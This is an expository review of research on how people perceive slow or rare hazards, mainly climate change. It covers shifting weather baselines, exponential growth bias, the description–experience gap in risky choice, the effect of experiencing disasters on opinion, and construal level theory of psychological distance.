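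People who judge the weather against a baseline of recent years can miss a large change. Suppose a town warms by half a degree every ten years, and its residents compare each summer with summers about four years earlier. Each summer will seem only 0.2 degrees too warm, which is much less than the ordinary difference between one year and the next. This will still be true after fifty years, when the town is 2.5 degrees warmer. Moore and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation with a climate model and a scenario of very high emissions. Even in that scenario, the average American would experience temperatures only slightly above the moving baseline throughout the century, and about a quarter of years would seem cooler than expected.

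Moore and colleagues checked whether people had stopped remarking on the temperatures because they had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative even after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather still made people unhappy although they had stopped remarking on it.

That result complicates the idea that slow hazards fail to cause alarm because they evoke no unpleasant feelings, since people stopped commenting while the unpleasant feeling lasted. But a bad mood during a heatwave is different from worry about the climate, and a person may not connect the two. People may also worry without commenting, since they can learn about global warming from the news without noticing any change in their local weather. In a preliminary analysis, Moore and colleagues found that belief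 in climate change varied between counties according to how warm recent weather had been relative to the moving baseline. They call for more work on that link and on the role of journalists, who may stop covering unusual heat before their readers stop discussing it.

The finding also applies only to average temperatures. Storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to, and *A social science research agenda to accelerate public engagement* (2023) treats it as an open question whether baselines shift for extreme weather as they have for declining wildlife. Some evidence suggests particular days can stand out from a gradual trend. In *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, Hyde and Albarracín (2023) matched survey answers with local temperature records in the United States. People were more likely to think excessive heat was getting worse if their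 county had broken more heat records in 2022, even after allowing for average temperature and the number of extremely hot days. Sixteen record days were associated with about as large a difference in perception as the gap between an average Democrat and a political independent.

People cannot feel that a day has broken a record, so someone has to look it up and announce it. A record compares today with every earlier day in the data, so its baseline goes back much further than two to eight years. The announcement therefore turns a gradual rise into an event and restores a comparison with the more distant past that people no longer make themselves.

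### One trend, two charts

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) made a similar conversion in the laboratory. They invented a town whose winters were gradually getting warmer. Some participants saw a chart of its winter temperatures, while others saw a chart of binary data (data with only two possible values), which showed whether the town's lake had frozen each year. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, a post about the research, the two sets of data had matching correlations, so neither chart contained a stronger trend over time.

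Compared with the group that saw temperatures, people who saw the lake chart thought that climate change had affected the town more. They also thought that the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The result held with real lake and temperature records. The experiments had 799 participants in total, according to the preprint. Grist, an environmental news site, reported that people who saw the lake chart perceived more abrupt changes.

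A threshold can make steady warming look abrupt. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below zero, and winters vary around their long-run average with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. When the long-run average is −2, the lake freezes in about nine winters out of ten. When it has risen to +1, the lake freezes in only one winter out of four. A chart of winter temperatures would show these three degrees of warming as a gradual rise partly hidden by year-to-year variation, while a chart of whether the lake froze would show a long run of frozen winters followed by mostly unfrozen ones.

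*Informing the Boiling Frog* mentions emotional connection as another possible explanation. Unlike a temperature, a frozen lake brings skating and fishing to mind, so the chart might have worked partly because people care about the lake. That would not easily explain why they overestimated the change in temperature, unless they were using their feelings about the lake as evidence, as the affect heuristic predicts.

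Both charts showed equally slow warming, so slowness alone cannot explain why one group saw less impact than the other. Participants rated how much a fictional town had changed, and they could see a large change without being worried, so the experiment does not establish that a chart of frozen lakes would produce alarm.

### Slow at first, then very large

Some hazards accelerate. If one person in a city of about a million catches an infection, and the number of people who have had it doubles every week, everyone will have had it after 20 weeks. After ten weeks, the total is only 1,024, or about one person in a thousand. After 13 weeks it is still below 1%, and it doesn't reach half the city until week 19. For most of its course the epidemic looks like a small problem that is growing slowly, although its growth rate never changes.

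Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed it in 1975 when they asked people to continue a series of growing numbers by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar summarize the results with a simple model in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977). If a quantity grows as e^(bx), where x is the number of steps and b sets the growth rate, people continue it as though each step multiplied it by αe^(βb). Both α and β should equal 1, but for most people β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

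In the infected city example, the model with α at 1 and β at 0.2 implies that a person treats a weekly doubling as growth of about 15% a week, because 2 to the power of 0.2 is about 1.15. From the 1,024 cases in week ten, she would predict about 4,100 for week 20, but the correct total is over a million. More observations would probably not help her, since Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978) that a longer series did not improve forecasts.

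Timmers and Wagenaar had more success with inverting the series. For example, they suggested showing the shrinking amount of land available per person instead of the growing population. When they gave 35 Dutch students falling series, the typical value of β rose to between 0.5 and 0.7, and about a quarter of the students answered correctly. A falling series gets most of the way to its end point in the first few numbers, so people have less left to imagine.

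Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the original experiment flawed research that scientists nevertheless cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. But *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* also found the bias in an experiment with 122 participants during the pandemic. They greatly underestimated the growth of an epidemic, most of all when they saw it on a linear scale and the epidemic was further advanced.

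Exponential growth bias explains calm about an early epidemic better than calm about climate change, because global temperature has risen fairly steadily rather than doubling repeatedly. People do seem to make related mistakes about the climate. *Tipping points ahead*, a 2022 study of how laypeople respond to predictions of sudden change, cites research in which people neglected accumulation and feedback. Carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere faster than natural processes remove it, so it keeps accumulating even when emissions hold steady. Someone who misses this will expect the problem to stop growing as soon as emissions do, so its early, slow stage will seem less urgent.

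### Slowness or the absence of events

The evidence on weather is the best reason to think that slowness alone reduces attention. If people compare this year with a few years ago, the speed of the change determines how unusual this year seems. In a town that warmed ten times as fast as the one described above, every summer would seem two degrees too warm, and people would notice without any photograph or headline. The same reasoning applies to any gradual harm that people judge by recent experience.

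But people who are unsurprised by the weather may still worry about the climate. People can also judge a slow hazard very risky, as they did smoking. The frozen lake and the heat records suggest that people see a slow change as serious when someone marks the points where it crosses a threshold. On this evidence, slowness matters mainly because gradual change produces few such points on its own, and because people's expectations adjust between them. This matters politically if, as Moore and colleagues suggest, governments tend to act in short periods when the public is focused on a problem.

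Guyse and colleagues varied the timing but didn't include a vivid scene, and Liu and colleagues varied the display but not the timing. Neither experiment measured worry; the first measured preferences and the second measured perceived impact. A better test would describe a hazard that kills 100 people, and vary separately whether they die in one day or over ten years and whether the description includes a vivid scene. If slowness reduces worry only by removing events and images, people who read the same scene should worry equally whatever the timing.

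## Learning about rare disasters from statistics and from experience

Gradual change produces few striking events, and some of the worst, such as a once-in-a-century flood, may never hit a given town in a person's lifetime. Most people know about such disasters only from others. Weber's second claim was that learning about disasters this way worries people less than living through bad outcomes. The card experiments she cites do not straightforwardly support this, because people who read the odds gave a rare outcome more weight than people who drew the cards.

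### The description–experience gap

People make a decision from description when they choose after reading or hearing the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in a leaflet on a drug's side effects. They make a decision from experience when they choose after experiencing the outcomes themselves, one at a time, which is how most people decide whether to back up a computer. The description–experience gap is the difference between the choices people make in these two situations when the true odds are the same.

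Weber illustrates the gap with the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents who look it up learn that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever afterwards and about one in 14,000 has seizures, and some then refuse it. Their doctor knows the same figures but also remembers many children who had no trouble, and usually recommends the vaccine strongly. Experience isn't the only difference between them, since the doctor also has to consider public health. An experiment to isolate the effect of experience must give similar people the same odds, either as statistics or through experience.

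In 2004, Weber, Sharoni Shafir and Ann-Renée Blais showed 110 students two decks of 50 cards. Every card in one deck was worth $9. In the other, 45 cards were worth $10 and five were worth nothing, so a card from either deck was worth $9 on average. The students turned over cards and put them back until they knew which deck they wanted to draw from for real money, and only 24% chose the sure $9. Another 55 students saw only pie charts of the amounts and their probabilities, and 72% of them chose the sure $9. The one-in-ten chance of getting nothing apparently put off the students who saw it in a chart much more than those who learned about it by turning over cards.

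The students made five such choices, and in each the two decks had the same average value.

| Sure sum | Gamble | Chose the sure sum after sampling | Chose the sure sum after reading the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% chance of $10 | 68% | 40% |
| $3 | 50% chance of $6 | 39% | 25% |
| $9 | 90% chance of $10 | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | 50% chance of $2 | 58% | 24% |
| $6 | 50% chance of $12 | 42% | 45% |

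When the rare outcome was a $10 prize, the pattern reversed, and the students who had read the odds were more likely to gamble. We would expect this if reading the odds makes people give more weight to rare outcomes, good or bad. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the groups also differed by 34 points when choosing between a sure $1 and an even chance of $2, where neither outcome was rare.

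*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment with 100 students in Haifa. Half of the students read the odds. The other half pressed two unmarked buttons as often as they liked to see what each one paid. One problem resembled a decision about insurance, with a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

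The share of students choosing the option with the better average payoff differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems. In every problem, the difference was in the direction expected if people give rare events less weight when they learn about them from experience than from a description. Only 25 students in each group saw any one problem, so the percentages for each problem are rough, and in one problem the difference could easily have been chance. Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare. The rarest outcome in their problems had a probability of 2.5%, so they did not test events as rare as a 1-in-100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any given year.

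Most researchers at the time would have expected the choices of the students who read the odds. A person who maximises expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability p and adds up the results. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces p with a decision weight w(p) inferred from people's choices. For small probabilities, w(p) is larger than p, which helps to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Surprisingly, people who learned from experience chose as if w(p) were smaller than p.

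### Why quiet years are reassuring

Part of the explanation is that people see too few outcomes. If an event has probability p each time, and each time is independent of the others, the probability of never meeting it in n tries is

(1 − p)^n.

In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, students typically pressed each button about seven times. An outcome with a 10% chance on each press has about a 48% chance of never appearing in seven presses (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). Similarly, if a flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 74% chance of going 30 years without one (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74).

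The same arithmetic gives a 22% chance of exactly one flood in those 30 years and a chance of just under 4% of two or more. A resident who has seen one flood and relies on her own memory will put the risk at one in 30, more than three times the true figure. Across 1,000 such towns, estimates made this way would average about one in 100, which is about right. But in about 740 of the towns the estimate would be zero, so a poll would find most people unworried about floods even though the average estimate was accurate. Asking the neighbours would not help much, because a flood strikes a whole town at once and they have lived through the same quiet years.

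In 78% of cases in the Haifa experiment, the students' samples contained the rare event less often than its true odds implied, and this strongly affected their choices. Of the 25 students who faced a possible loss of 32 points, 12 had seen that loss less often than expected, and all 12 gambled. Only 6 of the other 13 did.

People may also give recent outcomes more weight than earlier ones. A simple learning rule describes this:

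V_new = V_old + a(x − V_old).

V is the person's current impression of an option, x is the latest outcome, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the impression moves towards that outcome. Each new outcome multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 1 − a.

Suppose that a flood does 100 units of damage and comes once a century on average, so the average damage is 1 unit a year. A resident who has never seen a flood starts with an impression, V, of 0, and her a is 0.2. When the river floods, V drops to −20, which is twenty times worse than the long-run average. Each quiet year then removes a fifth of what remains. After 14 quiet years V is about −0.9, and from then on she underestimates the danger until the river floods again. With these numbers she would be too calm in roughly 87% of years and too frightened in the rest. Weber likewise concludes that when people learn from experience,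 rare events have too little influence most of the time and too much just after they happen.

Hertwig and colleagues checked for such an effect by splitting each student's draws into an earlier and a later half. The average payoffs in the later half predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

### How much of the gap is missing information

Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's 2006 objection that a person who has never drawn the losing card does not know it exists, so her choice is not evidence of how she weighs rare losses. On this view the gap is mostly sampling error, the difference between the true odds and the frequencies a person happened to see. If people who have been lucky are calm about disasters only because they lack information, a good table of flood risks should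 correct them. The table may do much less if they also give little weight to rare events they know about.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) is the largest test of this objection, covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure, so the 36-point gap in the Haifa experiment was not typical. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were gambles, the gap was much smaller, and on one measure it almost disappeared. Residents who can choose a safe place to live, or full insurance, face something closer to a choice between a gamble and a sure thing, whereas for climate change as a whole no option is entirely safe.

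Wulff and colleagues identify sampling error as the largest single cause. People who decided for themselves when to stop drawing failed to see at least one of the possible outcomes in 36% of cases. But when experimenters reduced or removed the error, for example by requiring 100 draws or by dealing the outcomes in exactly their true proportions, the gap still averaged 14.8 points, with individual results between 3.5 and 26.1. Wulff and colleagues also picked out cases in which people happened to see roughly the true frequencies. They had enough data to look closely at six problems and found a gap in five.

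They do not give a percentage for sampling error's share of the gap, and the figures don't yield a reliable one. The gap in the controlled experiments, most of which offered a sure option, was 14.8 points, about a quarter smaller than the usual 20 or so for choices with such an option. That difference is not a reliable measure of sampling error's share because some of the methods only reduced the error, and forcing people to keep drawing may change how they judge what they see.

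It is also unclear whether people give too little weight to rare events they have experienced. Of the published analyses that Wulff and colleagues list, 12 found that people gave rare events too little weight for how often they had experienced them, and 14 found that they gave them too much. The safest conclusion is that people who rely on experience usually choose as if disasters were rarer than they are, mainly because they have seen fewer disasters than the true odds would predict.

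In the meta-analysis, later draws predicted choices better than earlier ones when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People can't choose when to stop experiencing the weather, so the laboratory results are weak evidence that they give more weight to recent weather. The Twitter study of unusual temperatures is better evidence, since people in it seemed to judge the weather against recent years.

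Disasters are extreme as well as rare, but most of these experiments used modest sums. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, a 2023 experiment with 250 students in Alberta, found that people underweighted a rare outcome less when it was also the most extreme one they could get. Experience may therefore reassure people less about catastrophes than the card-deck experiments suggest, at least if they have lived through one.

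### Is description really the weaker route to worry?

Weber predicts that reports about climate disasters will frighten people less than the odds warrant. But if people give too much weight to rare events they learn about from descriptions, these reports should frighten them more than the odds warrant. Her vaccine example also seems to count against her prediction, because the parents who read about seizures are more worried than the doctors who have watched thousands of injections.

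Part of the conflict comes from treating good and bad experience as the same thing. Weber says personal exposure to bad consequences, usually repeated, is the more effective way to make people worry. The doctors have had plenty of experience, but nearly all of it was good. Her position is consistent if both kinds of experience affect people more strongly than reports do. A flood would then alarm people more than a report about floods, and thirty dry years would reassure them more than the report worries them. This predicts that people whose region has not yet suffered noticeable harm will be calm, and that they would be even calmer without the reports.

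Weber's other answer is that people sometimes ignore small described risks instead of overweighting them, as when they fail to buy subsidised flood insurance. She suggests that overweighting may happen because people shown a pie chart spend about as much time on the small slice as on the large one, and so weight the two more equally. Whether people overweight a described risk or ignore it might then depend on where the hazard falls on the map of dread and unknown risk. If so, they would overweight a dreaded hazard with a probability of one in a thousand and ignore an undreaded one with the same probability.

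She offers this as a hypothesis worth testing, and the evidence for it has not grown stronger since. The only supporting experiment she cites is Rottenstreich and Hsee's work on kisses and electric shocks, which has replicated poorly. Flood insurance is also an ambiguous example. Householders who don't buy it may have dismissed the risk, but they may also expect the government to pay for repairs, have no money to spare, or never have seen the odds. Participants in an experiment have to look at the pie chart before they choose, whereas householders can throw the leaflet away.

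The laboratory results may also be less relevant to climate worry than the conflict implies. They measure choices between sums of money, and a student can take a sure $9 over a risky $10 without feeling worried. Scientists also describe continued warming under high emissions as close to certain, not as a rare event, and prospect theory holds that people give high probabilities too little weight. Overweighting should apply only to the unlikely catastrophes in the forecasts, such as the sudden collapse of an ice sheet.

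Dutt and Gonzalez, in *Climate Risk Communication*, presented the gambles as carbon taxes. Their 87 participants could pay $6 immediately or risk a later tax of $18 or $36. The later tax had a 20% or 80% chance of being charged and would fall due in 10 or 60 years, while their savings earned interest. Some participants read these terms, while the others learned them by pressing buttons and waiting one second for each year of delay.

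Both groups took the risk more often when the later tax was unlikely, but probability made a bigger difference to those who learned by pressing buttons. The size of the tax and the length of the delay affected only the people who had read about them, and doubling the tax did not make the button-pressers more cautious. A 60-second wait is very different from a 60-year one, and a 20% chance is not very rare. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people learn every aspect of a risk better from experience, because a written description can convey a loss too large or too distant for anyone to have experienced.

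### When people have both the odds and the experience

Outside the laboratory, people usually have some statistics and some personal experience. In *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard*, Royal (2016) used real money to simulate a rare environmental disaster, and compared participants' one-off insurance choices with their choices when they faced the same risk repeatedly. They took more risk when the choice was repeated. This fits the idea that a run of uneventful rounds weakens the effect of the stated odds.

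Ben Newell and colleagues studied the combination in more detail in 2016, using a computer game about where to live. Newell describes the game in an article republished by his university, UNSW (2015). The players, mostly students, chose a home in one of three villages in each of 400 rounds. They earned points every round but lost a large number if a disaster hit their house. One village had no disasters but earned players fewer points. Another had a disaster about once in ten rounds, which damaged a few of its houses. The third had one about once in 100 rounds, which damaged most of its houses. Any given house was equally likely to be hit in either dangerous village, and the players knew all the risks before they started.

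The groups differed only in what they learned about disasters as they played. Some players heard of a disaster only if it hit their own house. Others heard about every disaster in their village, and a further group heard about every disaster in either dangerous village. The best-informed players took the most risks. Newell's explanation is that they also saw how often no disaster happened. A player in the safe village could watch round after round in which houses in the dangerous villages stood undamaged and earned more than hers.

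Newell mentions similar findings from real disasters. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California, an analysis of house sales suggested that new buyers saw less risk as they learned more about the location and rate of earthquakes. After the 2011 Japanese tsunami, people in unaffected places became less worried about waves high enough to call for evacuation. Newell recommends telling people how disasters have accumulated over long periods instead of giving annual odds. For example, a count of four floods in one half-century and ten in the next leaves out the quiet years and shows the trend.

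*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments with the same game, covering 841 students and 1,611 disasters. A table of the risks stayed on the screen throughout. For half of each game, the safe village paid as much on average as the dangerous ones. For the other half, disasters did more damage, making the dangerous villages worth 25% less than the safe one. Players still chose a dangerous village 48% of the time in that half, compared with 59% when average payoffs were equal. The stated odds and the larger losses had a modest effect.

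Players were much more likely to move after a disaster damaged their own house than after a near miss, which made them only slightly more cautious. Large, rare disasters drove more people away than small, frequent ones, although the risk to each house was the same. This agrees with the finding that people dread concentrated deaths, and suggests that the scale of a disaster affects people's behaviour as well as their ratings. Some players repeatedly returned to the dangerous villages after being hit.

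The odds in this game are fixed and known, so players learn nothing about the next round from a disaster, and moving away afterwards is no more sensible than moving before. In a warming climate, however, a record flood may be evidence that the odds have changed. Losing points is also much milder than a real disaster, and Newell warns against generalising too far from the conditions of the game. The experiments do show that people can have the correct odds in front of them and still respond mainly to what has just happened.

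### Living through extreme weather

Weber ended her 2006 article by predicting that the problem would eventually correct itself. She expected people to learn very effectively from warming they experienced themselves, though perhaps too late. Much extreme weather has occurred since then, but it seems to have taught people less than she expected. Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019), in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?*, reviewed 73 papers on whether such experience changes opinion and found mixed results, with some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme events. The papers were hard to compare because they measured experience and opinion in so many different ways.

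When researchers ask people whether they have personally felt the effects of global warming, those who already believe in it are more likely to say yes. Weather records avoid this bias, and because local weather varies almost randomly from week to week, they allow something close to a natural experiment. Egan and Mullin (2012), in *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes*, matched Americans' survey answers to the temperature where they lived. For roughly every three degrees Fahrenheit that the previous week was warmer than normal, agreement that there was solid evidence of global warming rose by about one percentage point.

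A warm week has a small effect on people's concern about climate change, even though it is almost no evidence about the global climate. Disasters ought to have a larger effect. Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor (2016), in *Extreme weather events and climate change concern*, combined official American storm records with several years of a large election survey. People who had recently had more extreme weather nearby were modestly more concerned about climate change, but weather from longer ago made no difference. The learning rule predicts that concern will fade quickly like this after a rare event, but it could also have faded because local newspapers stopped writing about the storm.

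Wildfires have had a larger effect, measured in votes rather than survey answers. In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) studied Californian ballot measures that would have imposed costs to protect the climate or the environment. Support was five to six percentage points higher among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, and the effect was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres. This steep decline with distance resembles the difference between a direct hit and a near miss in Newell's game. Because the effect is so local, even a very large fire changes few votes in a state the size of California.

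The effect was concentrated in areas that vote Democratic, where most people already accepted that the climate was changing. In strongly Republican areas it was nearly zero. Prior belief can also influence what people think they have experienced. Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2013) surveyed the same Americans in 2008 and 2011 for *The relationship between personal experience and belief in the reality of global warming*. People who felt they had experienced global warming became more certain that it was real, and people who were already certain became more likely to report experiencing it. The first change occurred mainly among people who had paid little attention to the issue, and the second among those already engaged with it. Since about three-quarters of American adults were in the less engaged group, many people could still learn from experience.

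Even when a disaster raises concern, policy may not follow. *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which voters treat a disaster as evidence about the underlying hazard and give it too much weight, much as the learning rule implies. This makes cutting emissions seem more worthwhile. But the disaster also destroys income and creates a need for rebuilding, which leaves less money for climate policy just when voters most want it.

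Weber qualified her prediction in a footnote, saying that a hurricane or flood would change people's reactions to global warming only if they connected the two. Cologna and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, found a pattern consistent with this in a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Living where more people had been exposed to extreme weather mostly did not predict support for climate policies, but believing that climate change had affected such weather did. The survey can't establish whether the belief came before the support, because people who already favour climate policy may be more likely to blame climate change for a storm.

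The condition is hard to meet through experience alone. A woman whose house floods may fear the river for years afterwards, but she can't see whether warming has made such a flood twice as likely, because that requires comparing the actual climate with one without the added greenhouse gases. She can learn it only if other people describe it to her and she believes them.

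## Psychological distance and abstract thinking

Psychological distance is how far away something seems in time, space, social terms or likelihood. Much of what people hear about climate change concerns places where they do not live and decades they may not live to see. A popular explanation of public calm is that the problem feels remote, and campaigners often try to bring it closer, for instance by describing future heatwaves in the listener's own town. The best-known theory of psychological distance supports this approach less than campaigners tend to assume, and the theory has done badly in recent tests.

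### Construal level theory

The central claim of construal level theory is that the further away something seems, the more abstractly people think about it. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed the theory from 1998 onwards and set it out at length in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). A construal is a mental representation, and its level is how abstract it is. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, give the example of a piece of pie, which someone can think of concretely, as a homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust, or more abstractly, as a dessert.

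People measure psychological distance from themselves, here and now. An event can be distant because it will happen next year, on another continent, or to people unlike oneself, or because it will probably not happen at all. Trope and Liberman expected these four kinds of distance to affect thought in similar ways, because abstract ideas are more likely than concrete ones to remain useful when circumstances change. A request to "play a CD" is useless where nobody owns one, but "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere. Someone thinking about a remote time or place does not know the details, so it helps to think about whatever is likely to stay the same.

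The usual test of the theory is a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form, which lists everyday actions and offers two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing such actions either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often.

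To explain calm about a slow hazard by psychological distance, a psychologist has to show that people see the hazard as distant, that this distance makes them think about it abstractly, and that abstract thought weakens their worry or keeps them from acting. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a poll in which most people expected climate change to harm only their grandchildren would support the first claim but not the other two.

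### Discounting the future

A simpler explanation is that people care less about an outcome the later it comes. Economists call this discounting. If a person discounts at a constant rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth

B / (1 + r)^t

to her today. At 6% a year, preventing $100 of damage ten years from now is worth about $56, and preventing the same damage fifty years from now is worth about $5.

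Weber regarded discounting as mostly a restatement of the phenomenon. If people will pay very little to prevent harm in fifty years, an economist can calculate the discount rate that fits their choices, but the rate only measures how little they are willing to pay. Construal level theory at least offers a possible reason, that people represent the distant future differently from the near future.

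The two accounts can also lead to different predictions. Suppose a policy costs $60 and prevents $100 of damage ten years later. Someone who discounts at 6% a year rejects it, because the benefit is worth only $56 to her. If the government offers to start the policy in twenty years instead, constant discounting shrinks the cost and the benefit by the same factor, so she should still reject it. According to construal level theory, the delay could change her mind, because she would think more about the policy's purpose and less about the trouble it causes.

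A change of mind when a policy is delayed would not prove construal level theory, however. Many people discount the near future more steeply than the far future. A common formula for this gives a benefit or cost of B dollars in t years a present value of B / (1 + kt), where k is the discount rate. Suppose k is 0.1 and a policy costs a person $60 when it starts and brings her $100 ten years later. If it starts now, the benefit is worth $50 to her, so she rejects the policy. If it starts in twenty years, the cost is worth $20 to her now and the benefit $25, so she accepts it. Discounting alone can produce this reversal, without any abstract thought. To test the theory, researchers have to measure how abstractly people think as well as what they choose.

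### How distance could increase support

According to construal level theory, people who think abstractly give more weight to whether a goal is desirable and less to whether it is easy to reach. Soderberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Todorov, Goren and Trope in which people said how willing they would be to sign up for promotional campaigns, some attractive and others convenient. When a campaign was unlikely to take place, people became more willing to sign up for the attractive ones and less willing for the convenient ones.

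We might expect distance to increase support for cutting emissions, because the goal is desirable but inconvenient to reach. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, point out that the theory implies people will decide differently when an issue feels close, not necessarily that they will act more. People pay more attention to concrete costs and benefits when an issue feels close, and rely more on general values, such as their political ideology, when it feels distant. Thinking about the distant climate rather than a heating bill should then make an environmentalist more supportive of cutting emissions, and someone who dislikes regulation on principle less supportive.

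The evidence that psychological distance strengthens the influence of values is mixed. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judged bad deeds more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when the deeds were psychologically distant. Gong and Medin repeated the experiments and found the opposite. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* describes four larger studies meant to resolve the conflict. The studies found no systematic effect of distance in time, but social distance had an effect consistent with the 2008 result.

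Brügger and colleagues applied this reading of the theory to climate change in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*. They ran two experiments in which some participants focused on climate change as near and others as distant. When judging the risks and deciding what to support, participants with a near focus relied more on fear, while those with a distant focus relied more on their scepticism about climate change.

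If this is right, a campaign that makes climate change feel closer could change individual opinions a lot without changing the average. Suppose people who focus on distant effects all rate their support for a carbon tax at 6 out of 10. When they focus on local effects instead, the frightened half raise their rating to 8 and the calm half lower it to 4. The average is still 6, but the two groups are now 4 points apart.

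But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Brügger and colleagues found the expected combined effect of fear and nearness when they measured how much fear participants reported, but not when they tried to induce fear. People who report more fear of climate change probably differ from calmer people in many other ways, including how much they already know and which party they vote for, so self-reported fear cannot establish that fear itself mattered.

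### Where and when people expect the harm

The claim that people see climate change as distant is the easiest to check, because pollsters can ask them directly. In 2012 Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon published a survey of 1,822 people, chosen to represent the United Kingdom, that covered all four kinds of distance. According to Keller and colleagues, respondents generally saw climate change as close in time and space and likely to be real, but their answers about social distance were mixed. How distant climate change seemed to people was related to how concerned they were and whether they intended to act in more environmentally friendly ways.

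That relationship is less informative than it sounds, because some of the questions about distance were also questions about belief. The survey measured distance in likelihood with statements such as "I am uncertain that climate change is really happening". Someone who agrees with that will naturally be less concerned, whether or not she finds the problem remote. When Verplanken and colleagues gave a set of these questions to 306 Americans and Europeans, the answers fell into three groups, harm nearby, harm elsewhere and scepticism, rather than the four kinds of distance.

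In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed 27 polls from countries including China, the United States and Australia, and concluded that most people see climate change as happening now and close by. Ben Newell, the psychologist who studied the disaster game, describes the review in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*. Almost half of the Americans who answered a poll in 1997 already believed that climate change had begun.

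The figures depend a good deal on what the pollster asks. Reynolds (2024), in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*, reports a poll in which 82% of Europeans, 76% of Americans and 98% of Chinese respondents said climate change was affecting their everyday lives. In a British poll, only 21% said it had already affected them significantly. Two very large polls, with 100,000 respondents in 121 countries, found that 41% considered it a very serious issue in their own country. In twelve of the 27 polls, consistent majorities thought climate change had already arrived or would arrive within a few years, both in their country and in their local area. That is fewer than half of the polls, but it is enough to show that the public does not think of climate change only as a problem for distant places and future generations.

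People can also think climate change is happening where they live and still expect it to be worse elsewhere. Swiss and British respondents in a 2015 survey rated the global risks higher than the local ones. In a German survey about health, 972 people thought they were the least likely to suffer from climate change, Germans in general were more likely to, and the world's population was the most likely to. A researcher who compares these answers will conclude that climate change seems distant to people, while one who looks only at the answers about home may conclude that it seems close. The respondents may be right, since a resident of Zurich probably faces less danger than a farmer in a poor country that is already hot. Keller and colleagues found that people in relatively vulnerable countries, including farmers in Ghana and Puerto Rico and policy advisers in southern Africa, reported feeling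 very close to the effects.

Survey questions about distance can be ambiguous. Many surveys have asked whether people agree that climate change will mostly affect areas far away. People who think it will affect everywhere equally have to disagree, and so do people who think it won't affect anywhere. Fesenfeld and Rinscheid avoided this in surveys of more than 9,000 Germans and Americans by asking separately whether climate change was a serious problem today and whether it would be one for future generations. This let them distinguish people who saw only a future problem from people who saw no problem at all.

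The four kinds of distance do not always go together, although construal level theorists assume that they do. When British schoolchildren wrote questions for a panel of experts, they tended to place the present effects of global warming in faraway countries and its future effects closer to home. American engineering students thought that global warming was already harming nature but would not affect them personally until much later. More than half of the surveys in the review combined such answers into a single distance score, which hides these differences.

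### Distance and action

Distance may not explain inaction, because Van Valkengoed and colleagues found that people who think of climate change as remote do not reliably do less about it. Some studies found less action or less support for climate policy among these people, but others found no relationship and a few found the reverse. Reynolds mentions people who expected serious consequences for society but only weak ones for themselves, and who strongly supported climate policies, particularly when they expected developing countries to suffer. In the Swiss and British survey, support for policy was also most strongly related to the risks people saw in other parts of the world.

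These results fit the idea that distance brings out people's values, but they can be explained without it. Someone who believes that droughts will ruin millions of farmers abroad has a reason to support climate policy, whether she thinks about the droughts abstractly or concretely. The surveys also don't separate how far away people think the harm is from how bad they think it is. People who agree that poor countries face severe harm are partly judging how bad it is, and believing that the harm is severe would probably increase their support.

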